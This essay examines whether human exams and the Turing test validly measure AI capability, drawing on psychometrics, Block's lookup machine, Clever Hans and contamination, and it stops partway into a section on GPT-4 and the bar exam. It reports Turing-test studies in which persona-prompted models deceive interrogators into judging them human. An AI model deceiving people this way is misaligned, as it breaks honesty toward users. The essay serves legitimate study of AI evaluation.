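# Are human exams valid tests of AI capability?

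## What an exam score means, and the two positions

AI developers and researchers routinely give their systems exams written for people, such as bar exams, medical licensing exams, IQ tests and mathematics olympiad problems. The practice predates chatbots. In the mid-2010s, researchers tested programs on the science exams that American nine- and ten-year-olds take, and none came close to passing. Three years later, as Hernández-Orallo recounts in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, good results on school science exams already counted as a milestone. In 2023, OpenAI described GPT-4, a large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to continue a text), and published its results on university entrance tests and professional exams beside the score distributions of human candidates. Meta and Anthropic later published similar tables for their own models.

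Most readers of such a table rely on the *human-test analogy*, the inference that an AI which scores like a capable person on an exam has the capabilities such a person would have. There are two positions on this inference. The *sceptical view* is that human exams are invalid measures of AI until someone has validated them on AI systems. The *tracking view* is that all that matters is whether a test's score rises and falls with the capability of interest, however the system produces its answers. The two views disagree partly about AI but also, to a surprising extent, about what exam scores mean in general.

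### How an exam gets its meaning

Examiners use a small sample of questions to draw conclusions about a much broader ability. A law graduate's answers to two hundred questions matter as evidence of legal reasoning, which nobody can observe directly. Psychometricians, who study mental measurement, call such an unobserved attribute a *construct*. A test's *construct validity* is the degree to which it measures the construct its makers claim it measures.

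*Stop Judging AI Using Human Exams*, Roschelle's post on a computing magazine's blog, describes how exam makers justify such a conclusion. They write many candidate questions, or items, and try them on a sample of students. They keep only the items that separate stronger students from weaker ones. Then they compare scores on the finished exam with other measures of what the same people can do.

The usual mathematical tool for the sorting is *item response theory*. In its common two-parameter form, a candidate of ability θ answers an item correctly with probability

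P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a candidate has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a is its discrimination, which is how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point. Suppose two items are of average difficulty (b = 0). If a = 1.5, a candidate one standard deviation above the mean answers correctly 82% of the time, and a candidate one standard deviation below does so 18% of the time. If a = 0.2, the figures are 55% and 45%. An examiner drops the second item because it reveals almost nothing about a candidate's ability.

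Every quantity in that formula depends on a particular sample of people. The test makers estimate a and b from the sample's answers, and they usually set the scale of θ so that the sample's average ability is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. They also drop any item that every candidate gets right, even if it tests an important ability, because it can't distinguish between candidates. Human limits also shape exams in less formal ways. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) mentions the AIME, an American mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable by hand, so a model's marks on these problems are a poor guide to how it will do with larger numbers.

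The last stage relates test scores to performance outside the test, such as grades or later work. *Predictive validity* is the degree to which scores predict that performance. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the classic statement of construct validity, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagine an employer who does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks but may care a good deal about what the score on a block test predicts. They hold that a full description of predictive validity includes both the correlation and the conditions and sample that yielded it. A correlation of 0.5 among applicants for one job in one country describes those applicants and may not hold for other groups.

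Roschelle concludes that none of this guarantees anything for a test-taker that is not human. Nobody gave the statistical model the data needed to distinguish a deep AI system from a shallow one. He is right, but this conclusion is weaker than the title of his post. Without a guarantee that scores carry over, we have reason to check whether they do, but we don't yet have reason to think they don't.

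### Three accounts of validity

What looking would involve depends on what one takes validity to be, and psychologists have never agreed on that. Three accounts matter here.

Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", and held that the attribute gets its meaning from the laws it appears in. They called the system of these laws a *nomological network*. It links constructs to one another and, at some points, to things anyone can observe. Validating a test means checking whether its scores behave as the network predicts. In their example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation alone could mean several things, but the test also correlates 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their fraternity brothers and 0.68 with an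 established anxiety scale, while it has almost no relation to social class or vocational aims. This pattern fits the view that the test measures proneness to anxiety and counts against the view that it measures academic ambition.

Read literally, "attribute of people" excludes machines, but the method does not depend on the phrase. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, thinks this account is the best one available for language models. He proposes that researchers write down the network before they build any test. They might start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognition, which groups narrow tasks under broad capabilities and places a general factor above them. They would then test many models on many tasks and check for the expected correlations. This is much easier with models than with people,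 who rarely agree to sit dozens of tests. Suppose a model scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, as some studies suggest happens, although the two go together in people. Either the reasoning test is bad or the human network does not describe the model. Freiesleben admits that there is no simple way to tell which, but he is inclined to suspect the test first.

Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane held that what needs defending is the interpretation or use of a score, rather than the test itself. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out a four-step procedure for doing this in machine learning: state the intended inference exactly, list the conditions under which it would hold, gather evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. The process is then repeated. The list of conditions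 is longer for a machine than for a person. It would include, for instance, that the questions were not in the model's training data and that its marks do not depend on accidents of wording. Freiesleben sees the account's weakness as offering little help with saying what reasoning is, and an examiner who does not know that can hardly list the conditions for having measured it. Messick also considered the social consequences of using a test relevant to validity, and critics complain that this leaves the concept without clear limits.

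The third account, from *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), is that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and "variations in the attribute causally produce variation in the measurement outcomes". Correlation is not enough on this account. A bathroom scale doesn't measure height, even though height and weight correlate quite closely among adults, because the scale registers differences in weight. For an exam to be a valid test of a machine's reasoning ability, that ability must exist, and differences in it must produce the differences in marks.

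Freiesleben finds the requirement too demanding. He thinks it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning rather than behave in ways that resemble it. Researchers who study the internals of models have found mechanisms for addition and for representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but nothing comparable for reasoning in general. However, experimenters can change a model's internal parameters, training data or input text and measure the effect on its score. They have never had that freedom with people, so causal claims about tests may be easier to check on models.

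We don't need to choose among the three accounts before going further. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the causal account as a view of what validity is and Kane's as a view of how someone becomes justified in claiming that a test is valid, and the two seem compatible.

### The case for scepticism

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) give the fullest statement of the sceptical view in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML whose subtitle begins "Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests". They ask the reader to picture a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may well return a number, but a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died, and a reading of 70 would be no more informative, because the arm has no pulse.

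Sühr and colleagues argue that language models relate to human tests roughly as the arm relates to the monitor. Test makers start from a theory of the construct, write items for a target population, collect answers from a sample of it, and revise the items until statistical checks show that they relate to each other as the theory predicts. A score is meaningful only after this process. A language model given the finished test still gets a score, but two things may have gone wrong. The model does not belong to the population on which the makers estimated the relation between items and trait, so the relation may not hold for it. Sühr and colleagues call this population mismatch. The second problem, construct mismatch, is more fundamental. Psychologists abstracted the trait from the behaviour of creatures with bodies and social lives, and language models may not differ along it at all. Sühr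 and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to read the score as a measurement of the human trait anyway.

Their milder comparison is perhaps more persuasive than the one with the robot. Nobody uses the SAT, a test for university applicants, to assess young children. Although children are human too, the SAT is the wrong test for them because its makers designed it for older adolescents.

Their technical demand is for *measurement invariance*, which means that two test-takers with the same level of the construct have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they come from. They hold that no comparison between groups is valid without it, and that researchers who compare models with people regularly fail to check for it. They also object that many claims about machine traits run very little risk of refutation, as a good theory should. As an example, they invent a benchmark (a standard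 set of test problems for AI) called IntelliBench. Its makers say that it measures general intelligence, and their proof is that models which do well on other benchmarks also do well on this one. But all the benchmarks might instead reflect how much computation went into training the models.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, urges similar caution in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, a chapter for the OECD. Exam makers do not test abilities that all their candidates share, such as common sense. They also give no credit for answering "I don't know", although recognising the limits of one's knowledge is often vital in real work. An employer can conclude with some confidence that a person who passes knows the material, but Davis calls the same conclusion about an AI system "altogether unreliable".

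Most of his examples are out of date. He wrote when GPT-3 was new, and he had in mind programs that could say what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts but might not know whether one can fold a watermelon. That no longer describes the best systems. His argument still holds, because it is about examiners. People who have only ever examined people had no reason to test for abilities that everyone has, so an exam score won't reveal whether a machine lacks them. Hernández-Orallo's six reasons against giving human tests to AI have also aged unevenly. One was that when "AI" passed two different tests, two different systems had typically passed them, and general-purpose models have largely removed that objection. Another was that human tests lack measurement invariance outside the human population, and progress in the models has not changed that.

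The sceptics' remedy is to calibrate a test on the population that will take it, but the population of AI systems is hard to define. Sühr and colleagues count about 4,500 models on one public leaderboard, many of them variants of a very few originals, and new ones keep arriving. They call this an open problem and concede that defining such a population might be impossible, in which case the field would need methods that do not require one. Hernández-Orallo already asks for something similar, a scale that does not depend on who takes the test. But if machines can be measured without a reference population, then a human reference population cannot by itself make an exam invalid for them.

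### The case for tracking

Many instruments are now used beyond the setting in which people first learned to trust them. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer. People first judged heat by touch, and they accepted the mercury thermometer because its readings agreed with touch. The readings then proved more regular than touch (samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading), and a theory later explained why. Physicists now speak of the temperature of the sun and the temperature of a gas in a laboratory as the same quantity, though they measure the two in entirely different ways.

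A bathroom scale would weigh the robot arm correctly, even though it was made for people. A chart that converts weight into height would fail if it was based on measurements of people. The heart-rate monitor fails because the arm has no pulse. The validity of an exam for a language model depends on whether the model's legal reasoning or mathematical skill is more like weight, which the arm has, or pulse, which it lacks, and an analogy can't settle that question.

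Borsboom and colleagues' definition is the best theoretical support for the tracking view. It requires that the attribute exist and that differences in it cause differences in the score, and it doesn't mention a population. A test that meets both conditions among machines therefore measures the attribute in machines, even if its makers tried the items on teenagers. But the causal link has to hold for the test-takers in question, and it can fail among machines even if it holds among people.

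Few writers explicitly argue that all that matters is whether a score tracks capability. People mostly seem to assume it when they read leaderboards. Published views that come closest to this position tend to be more careful. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, for example, warn against dismissing a machine's ability because it works differently from ours. To be defensible, the position must require that the score track the capability in the systems being tested, over the range that matters, and that it continue to do so after developers start optimizing for the test.

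Scores can also understate capability, a point in the tracking view's favour that sceptics sometimes overlook. *Competence* is what a system can do under good conditions, while *performance* is what it does on a given occasion. An *auxiliary demand* is something a test requires that is not part of the capability it is meant to measure, and it can make performance fall short of competence. Cronbach and Meehl recognised this problem in school testing. If pupils fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, their low marks don't show that they are bad at mathematics. For machines, the auxiliary demand may be a rigid answer format, which Bean and colleagues found in 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed. Such formats can themselves be hard for a model, so a low score may reflect difficulty with the format rather than a lack of the capability being tested.

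### Skill and recall: a worked example

A small calculation makes the disagreement easier to handle. Imagine an exam whose score depends on two things, skill at reasoning and recall of stored material:

score = 0.6 × skill + 0.4 × recall

Among people, reasoning and recall each follow a normal distribution, standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The two correlate at 0.7 among people, because those who study a subject tend to reason better in it and remember more of it.

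The variance of the score among people is 0.36 + 0.16 + (2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.856, so the standard deviation is about 0.925. The covariance of score and skill is 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.7) = 0.88, so their correlation is 0.88 / 0.925, or about 0.95. This is an excellent exam by the ordinary standards of testing, and an employer who used it to hire people would seldom be wrong.

Now suppose a machine takes the exam. Its skill is 0, the human average, but its recall is +5, far beyond anyone's. It scores 0.4 × 5 = 2.0, which is 2.16 standard deviations above the human mean and higher than about 98% of people. For a *person* with that score, the best estimate of skill is (0.88 / 0.856) × 2.0, or about +2.06, with a standard deviation of only 0.31. Anyone who applies this estimate to the machine will confidently overestimate its skill by about two standard deviations.

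The exam was marked correctly, but the correlation of 0.7 between recall and skill does not hold for the machine. In people, high recall is good evidence of high skill, and the exam makers could rely on that without knowing it. The machine has high recall without the skill. Hernández-Orallo makes the general point that when psychologists draw up lists of abilities from human data, they may group quite different things under one heading simply because they go together in our species. The example also shows a failure of measurement invariance. People with a skill of 0 score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.29, while the machine, with the same skill, scores seven of those standard deviations higher.

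*Contamination*, the presence of test questions or close variants of them in a model's training data, is the extreme case, in which the model recalls the answers themselves. Coaching is an earlier, similar problem in human testing. Cronbach and Meehl cite the rule that a test can still be considered a measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the pupil's marks, but is a poor measure if coaching raises only the marks.

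Suppose instead that the exam depends on skill alone, so that score = skill. The machine and a person of average skill both get 0, and a reader who knows only the mark draws the right conclusion in both cases. This second exam may have been written with only people in mind and tried only on people, but it still works for the machine. The first exam's defect therefore cannot be that it was developed for people.

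That supports the tracking view only if we can tell which of the two exams we have. Among people, scores on the two correlate at 0.95, so the usual human data would barely distinguish them, and the noise in a real exam would make it harder still. The evidence that does distinguish them comes from machines, in which skill and recall are less closely linked. On this reading, the sceptics are asking for that evidence when they demand fresh validation.

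Borsboom's definition does not remove the need for it either. If a candidate's skill rises by 1, the score on the first exam rises by 0.6, whether the candidate is a machine or a person, so the exam meets the causal condition for skill. It also meets the condition for recall. The definition allows other things to affect the score, so a test can satisfy it and still give a badly wrong idea of how a machine compares with a person.

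The first exam can still rank machines by skill if they all have the same recall. When recall is +5, the score is 0.6 × skill + 2, so a machine with a skill of 1 scores 2.6 and ranks above a machine of average skill, which scores 2.0. If recall varies, the ranking can be wrong. A machine with a skill of −1 and a recall of +7 scores 2.2, which puts it above the machine with average skill and a recall of +5. Sühr and colleagues accept such rankings only if the models have learned from the same data, a condition that plays much the same role as equal recall does here.

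The numbers are invented. For a real exam, we would have to find out how much weight the second term has and how far the machine departs from the human pattern. The answer may differ between exams, or between one year's models and the next.

### Where the burden of proof falls

Both sides agree that a test should measure what its makers say it measures. In an appendix, Sühr and colleagues adopt Borsboom's definition of validity, the one that best suits their opponents. The two sides disagree about who has the burden of proof. Sceptics treat a human exam score as uninformative about a machine until someone shows otherwise, mostly by showing that the machine's answers have the same statistical structure as people's. Defenders of tracking are more willing to treat the score as informative until it clearly fails to match the capability, and they look for evidence outside the test, in what the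 system can do when given the work.

Neither kind of evidence is complete. Exam items might correlate differently in machines than in people, yet the total score could still track the capability. A score might also predict well among this year's models, whose recall happens to be similar, but poorly among next year's.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that a conclusion needs more support the further it goes beyond the test result. Suppose a system solves olympiad problems accurately. One person concludes that it will also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, and another that it has reached the level of a human expert in mathematical reasoning. Both start from the same evidence, but the second conclusion goes much further beyond it and so needs much more support. The same holds for the worked example. Someone who says only that the machine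 will do well on next year's paper doesn't need to know how skill and recall go together in people. Someone who says that it reasons like the top 2% of people is relying on the figure of 0.7 and should have checked it. This seems the most workable of the positions, and it is familiar to the sceptics, since Olawale Salaudeen also co-wrote *Position*. On this view, the question "is this exam valid for AI?" can't be answered until someone specifies what they want to conclude from the result.

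In practice, much of this work is not done. Bean and colleagues screened 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. Using keywords, an automatic screen and manual review, they found 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then coded what each paper claimed to measure and how. On the 46 papers that two reviewers read independently, agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but the broad figures are probably still reliable.

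Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues describe 38.2% of benchmarks in one place as drawing on human exams and other pre-existing sources, and in another as reusing data from earlier benchmarks or human exams. The share that comes from human exams alone is therefore uncertain, though borrowing of some kind is clearly common. The makers of a borrowed test inherit someone else's choices about what to ask and how to mark it, and they run a greater risk of contamination because the questions have been in circulation for longer.

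Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, and 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates when comparing results. About a third (32.4%) included a human baseline, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. A sceptic and a defender of tracking could both use that kind of comparison as evidence.

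## Turing's imitation game and whether the method of answering matters

The imaginary machine with average skill and an enormous memory outscored 98% of people by a method no person could use. In 1950, Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose work underlies modern computing, answered the question of whether such a method should count against a machine. The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known reply three decades later.

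### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game for three players. A man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version that researchers now call the Turing test, the interrogator questions a person and a machine and has to pick out the person.

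Players in the game type their answers, so the judge cannot see or hear them, and the questions can cover almost anything people do with their minds. Turing's examples include writing a sonnet, doing a sum and choosing a chess move. Part of the sceptics' complaint about exams does not apply to the game, because nobody calibrated its questions on a sample of people. But the game makes resemblance to a person the standard of success, and Turing recognised the objection to that.

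Turing wrote that a man pretending to be a machine would do badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. He then considered the objection that a machine might lose the game because it does something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". He called this objection very strong, but replied that if someone builds a machine that plays the game well anyway, "we need not be troubled by this objection". This reply covers only machines that pass. Turing concedes that a machine could think and still fail, so a failure proves little, but he holds that a pass would be enough.

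One of Turing's examples shows how the handicap works. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, the witness pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105,621 instead of the correct 105,721. A machine would have revealed itself by giving the right answer immediately.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on models that imitate particular individuals, points out that this forecast was separate from the test, though people often quote it as the pass mark.

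### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block set out to show that passing Turing's test would not be enough to establish intelligence. He first removed the human judge, because a judge can be too strict with a machine that has an odd style and too easily fooled by one that has no intelligence. His example of a machine that fools people was ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. It picks out key words and turns them into questions, so if a user mentions their father, it responds with a request to say more about him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

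Block therefore considered a stricter definition of conversational intelligence, as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, and described a machine that meets it. English has a finite number of words, and people can type only so many in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A large team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine picks one of the conversations that begin with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence. It repeats this process until the hour is over.

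Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it replies sensibly to everything. If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who holds his own against two chess grandmasters at once. Anyone who admires the man's chess stops when they learn that he is copying each grandmaster's moves against the other.

Block claims only that at least one way of producing good answers, looking them up, is not intelligent. He denies that this is prejudice in favour of human methods. If Martians traded with us, wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, he says, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently. He admits that he cannot say much about what intelligent ways of answering have in common.

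The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, thinks this largely defeats the argument, because any buildable system that passes a rigorous test must be doing something more interesting than lookup. Language models in particular are far smaller than the text they learned from. Block answers the objection by saying that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is refuting a definition of intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, disputes even that, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

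Block and Gilestro are compatible when it comes to interpreting a test score. Conversing well in a long and unpredictable exchange is strong evidence of more than storage, even though it isn't the same thing as intelligence. A good exam score is much weaker evidence. Lookup is impossible in Turing's game because the number of possible conversations is astronomical, whereas a published exam has a fixed set of questions. The answer key to two hundred questions with four options each takes up 400 bits, or 50 bytes, and a model far smaller than its training data has ample room for it.

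### Competence without resemblance

If looking up answers is the wrong kind of method and a Martian's method may be the right kind, something other than similarity to humans must separate them. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, propose generality, meaning that a competent system has a method that also works on problems it has not met before. Performance does not always reflect competence, since a student who cheats performs well without being competent, and a competent student who panics may perform badly.

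Millière and Rathkopf's main example is addition. Suppose one machine stores the sum of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 in a table of a million entries. It will get full marks on any addition exam within that range, but it can't answer 1,000 + 1. Another machine has learned a general procedure for adding, though not the one children learn at school, and it can answer both the exam and the new question. Millière and Rathkopf count only the second machine as competent, and the strangeness of its procedure doesn't affect their judgment.

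A real network can contain both a lookup table and a general method. Millière and Rathkopf cite work by Nanda and colleagues on small networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Such a network can form a general algorithm for adding while it still holds memorised answers. Those answers interfere with its results on new problems until a later phase of training removes them, so its score before then understates how well the algorithm works.

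Millière and Rathkopf call it *mechanistic chauvinism* to assume that a machine's success doesn't show real competence merely because its method differs from ours. Gilestro makes the complaint more harshly, saying that critics define real intelligence so that a machine cannot qualify, and then call whatever it does mimicry. He traces this move back to Thomas Jefferson's dismissal of the enslaved poet Phillis Wheatley, while insisting that the moral situations are not comparable. He also argues that nobody discounts a human expert's knowledge because it came from books. That is fair for general learning, but it is less convincing when he extends it to complaints about contamination, because researchers can set new questions to check whether a model has merely stored an exam's answers.

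A critic might answer that human thought is the proper standard because it is the only undisputed example of thinking in language, and because language models learned from human text. Millière and Rathkopf accept that researchers can start by looking for capacities like ours, as long as they don't require the likeness and are willing to revise their list of capacities as they learn how the machines work. If the definition of a capacity included facts about brains, no silicon system could have it, and we would know that without an experiment.

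### Failures that do not show incompetence

The opposite mistake is to treat every failure as evidence of a lack of competence. Millière and Rathkopf call this *auxiliary oversight* and think researchers who worry about overestimating machines are especially prone to it.

They take their first example from Hu and Frank, who studied whether language models are sensitive to grammar. One method is to show a model the sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better. Another is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences, since a model that tracks grammar should assign a higher probability to the correct one. Comparing probabilities often gave better results than asking. Answering a question about grammar is an extra task, and some models that could tell the sentences apart could not do it. Most people would not notice this extra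 task, so a test written by people can easily contain one.

Lampinen's example concerns unequal preparation. An earlier study by Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested clauses, as in "the keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given the sentences with no introduction. When Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on. The same concern applies to exams, because a law graduate has usually worked through practice papers, and a few examples in the prompt may be the nearest thing a model gets.

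A model may also fail because it was allowed too little computation. Many models that get a problem wrong when they must answer at once can solve it when they write out intermediate steps. In one experiment, a model was given a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and needs larger jars, and had to complete it by naming what was too big. With no change in its training, the model preferred "jars" after a few internal processing steps and "glow sticks" after more.

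Defenders of a model could use such cases to excuse any failure. Millière and Rathkopf set two conditions. An auxiliary demand must lower performance, and it must be conceptually independent of the capacity under test. Experiments can test the first condition, but the second depends on how one defines the capacity, and people can disagree about that in good faith. In a dispute over letter-based analogy puzzles, for instance, the two sides disagree about whether counting positions in an alphabet is part of the reasoning or a distraction from it.

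### Clever Hans

Successes need the same scrutiny, because a right answer may come from a cue that the examiner never intended to give. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies analogy and abstraction, makes this case in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her keynote at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

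Her best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse in early-1900s Germany that answered questions by tapping a hoof. He did arithmetic, read clocks, recognised playing cards and identified composers. Observers suspected that his trainer was signalling to him, but Hans could perform when the trainer was away, and an official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when the questioner's face was hidden. Hans had been watching for small changes of expression that told him when to stop tapping. The questioners did not know they were making them, and Pfungst could not suppress his own even when he tried.

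Psychologists who study infants have to be just as suspicious. In 2007, researchers showed babies a puppet that tried to climb a hill while one character helped it up and another pushed it down. Nearly all the babies reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer kindness. In 2012, a team led by Scarf noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the other scenes, the babies preferred the character who pushed the climber down. The first team objected in 2015 that Scarf's version had made the climber's goal harder to see. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell uses this example because such persistence is rare in AI research.

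She wants AI researchers to adopt six habits from people who study babies and animals. They should watch for their own tendency to see human qualities where there are none (what looks like a happy smile on a monkey is a sign of terror), and design control experiments that could reveal whether a system succeeded by some other strategy. They should also vary the test items, investigate how the system gets its answers, separate competence from performance, and study its errors, including disappointing results. Hu and Frank's work is also one of her examples. She differs from Millière and Rathkopf mainly in which mistake worries her more.

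### Can the tracking view ignore method?

Hans is a useful test of the tracking view because his scores were so good. They held up on new questions, in several subjects and with different questioners. They would usually have predicted his next score correctly, provided that someone who knew the answer was standing in front of him. His score therefore tracked arithmetic only when his arithmetic would have been useless, because someone there had already solved the sum.

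A defender of tracking can reply that the examiners tested him in the wrong conditions. If they had tried him on the job, with questioners who needed the answer, they would have found him out without any theory about faces. This is a good reply, because if a test samples fairly from the situations in which people will use a system, its score predicts performance there whatever the method. The machine with the table of a million sums is a perfectly good adding machine for a shopkeeper who never deals with numbers above 999.

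The trouble comes when a system is used for tasks beyond those anyone has sampled. An examiner can vary the questions in endless ways but has time for only a few, and a hypothesis about the method of answering helps to choose them. For example, Pfungst had reason to block the horse's view of the questioner rather than change an arbitrary detail of the stable. The same approach has worked on language models. Mitchell describes a study that started from the fact that GPT-4 had learned to predict the next piece of text. The model made more errors when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text than on an equivalent task where the answer was a likely one, a difference that a single overall score would have hidden.

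On the tracking view, then, a machine need not think as we do, but researchers usually need some idea of how it gets its answers. They can often get that idea from behaviour alone, as Pfungst did with the horse. Millière, in *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, is less optimistic. He argues that there are hard limits on what anyone can infer about intelligence from behaviour, so researchers should uncover the mechanisms themselves. That is valuable where possible, but he and Rathkopf also warn that researchers may find a circuit in a large network that contributes little to what the network does. Researchers therefore also need to check any mechanism they find against behaviour.

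### Language models play the game

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran Turing's test with 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid online participants. In each round, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Jones and Bergen gave some systems only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, with some background information. They told others to also adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They included ELIZA to check that interrogators were paying attention.

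The table shows the share of games in which the interrogator judged the AI system to be the human. There were 1,023 games in total. A perfect imitation should score about 50%.

| System | Online participants | Students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 75.5% | 69.2% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with persona | 64.7% | 45.4% |
| LLaMa 3.1 without persona | 47.1% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 42.1% | 27.7% |
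| ELIZA | 27.4% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 25.4% | 16.7% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 did significantly better than the people it played against in both groups. In a further experiment, 205 online participants played 396 fifteen-minute games against GPT-5 and LLaMa 3.1. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that models passed in both the five-minute and fifteen-minute versions.

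These scores do not measure intelligence. The persona instructions roughly doubled GPT-4.5's overall score, from 36% to 73%, without improving its knowledge or reasoning. Without them, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA with either students or online participants. Every system also scored lower with students, so the result depends on the interrogators. Interrogators rarely asked the kind of question Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some of their most accurate verdicts relied on a witness not knowing something, which is more likely for a person than for a language model, so a wrong sum like the one in Turing's example would still help a machine pass as human.

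Jones and Bergen describe the test as measuring whether a system can stand in for a person without anyone noticing, and whether it can deceive. Bergen told the university that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and that the models could appear human but seemed less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

A newer model has since managed that part as well. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran the test in Finnish and expected the machine to fail, because Finnish is scarce in training data and everyday speech differs considerably from the written language. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment that the human players received and had it write its own role instructions. In 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. With so small a sample, a 95% interval for the gap between right and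 wrong verdicts runs from about −30 to +36 percentage points, so the judges may have had some ability to tell human from machine. The most common opening strategy, used by half of them, was to judge the language, often taking colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. Judgements on that basis were wrong more often than right.

Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the game measures whether a player can pass as a member of a particular social world. Sociologists have long run the game with human players, and in earlier games even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, found it hard to pass as majority Finns. Their difficulty is not evidence that they can't think, and Turing conceded that a machine could also fail the game and still be able to think.

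## GPT-4 and the bar exam

The abstract of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites only one of the report's exam results: GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score in about the top 10% of test takers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10%. A day after GPT-4's release, Illinois Tech announced in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) that the result proved an AI program could "perform complex legal tasks on par with or better than humans". This claim is a plain example of the human-test analogy. Lawyers and law students have since used such systems a great deal, so the score can now be compared with plenty of evidence from their use.

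### The exam and how researchers gave it to GPT-4

Most American states require a bar exam before anyone can practise law, and many use the Uniform Bar Exam, which the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes. The exam takes twelve hours over two days and is scored out of 400 points. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions on seven subjects, such as contracts and evidence, with less than two minutes for each question. Six half-hour essay questions are worth 120 points, and two 90-minute performance tests are worth 80. In each performance test, candidates receive a file of documents and a small library of law, often from an imaginary state, and write a memo or another document that a junior lawyer might produce. The library contains all the law they need, and candidates are warned not to rely on what they remember of similar cases. The pass mark ranges from 260 to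 273 depending on the state, and a strong result on one part can make up for a weak one on another.

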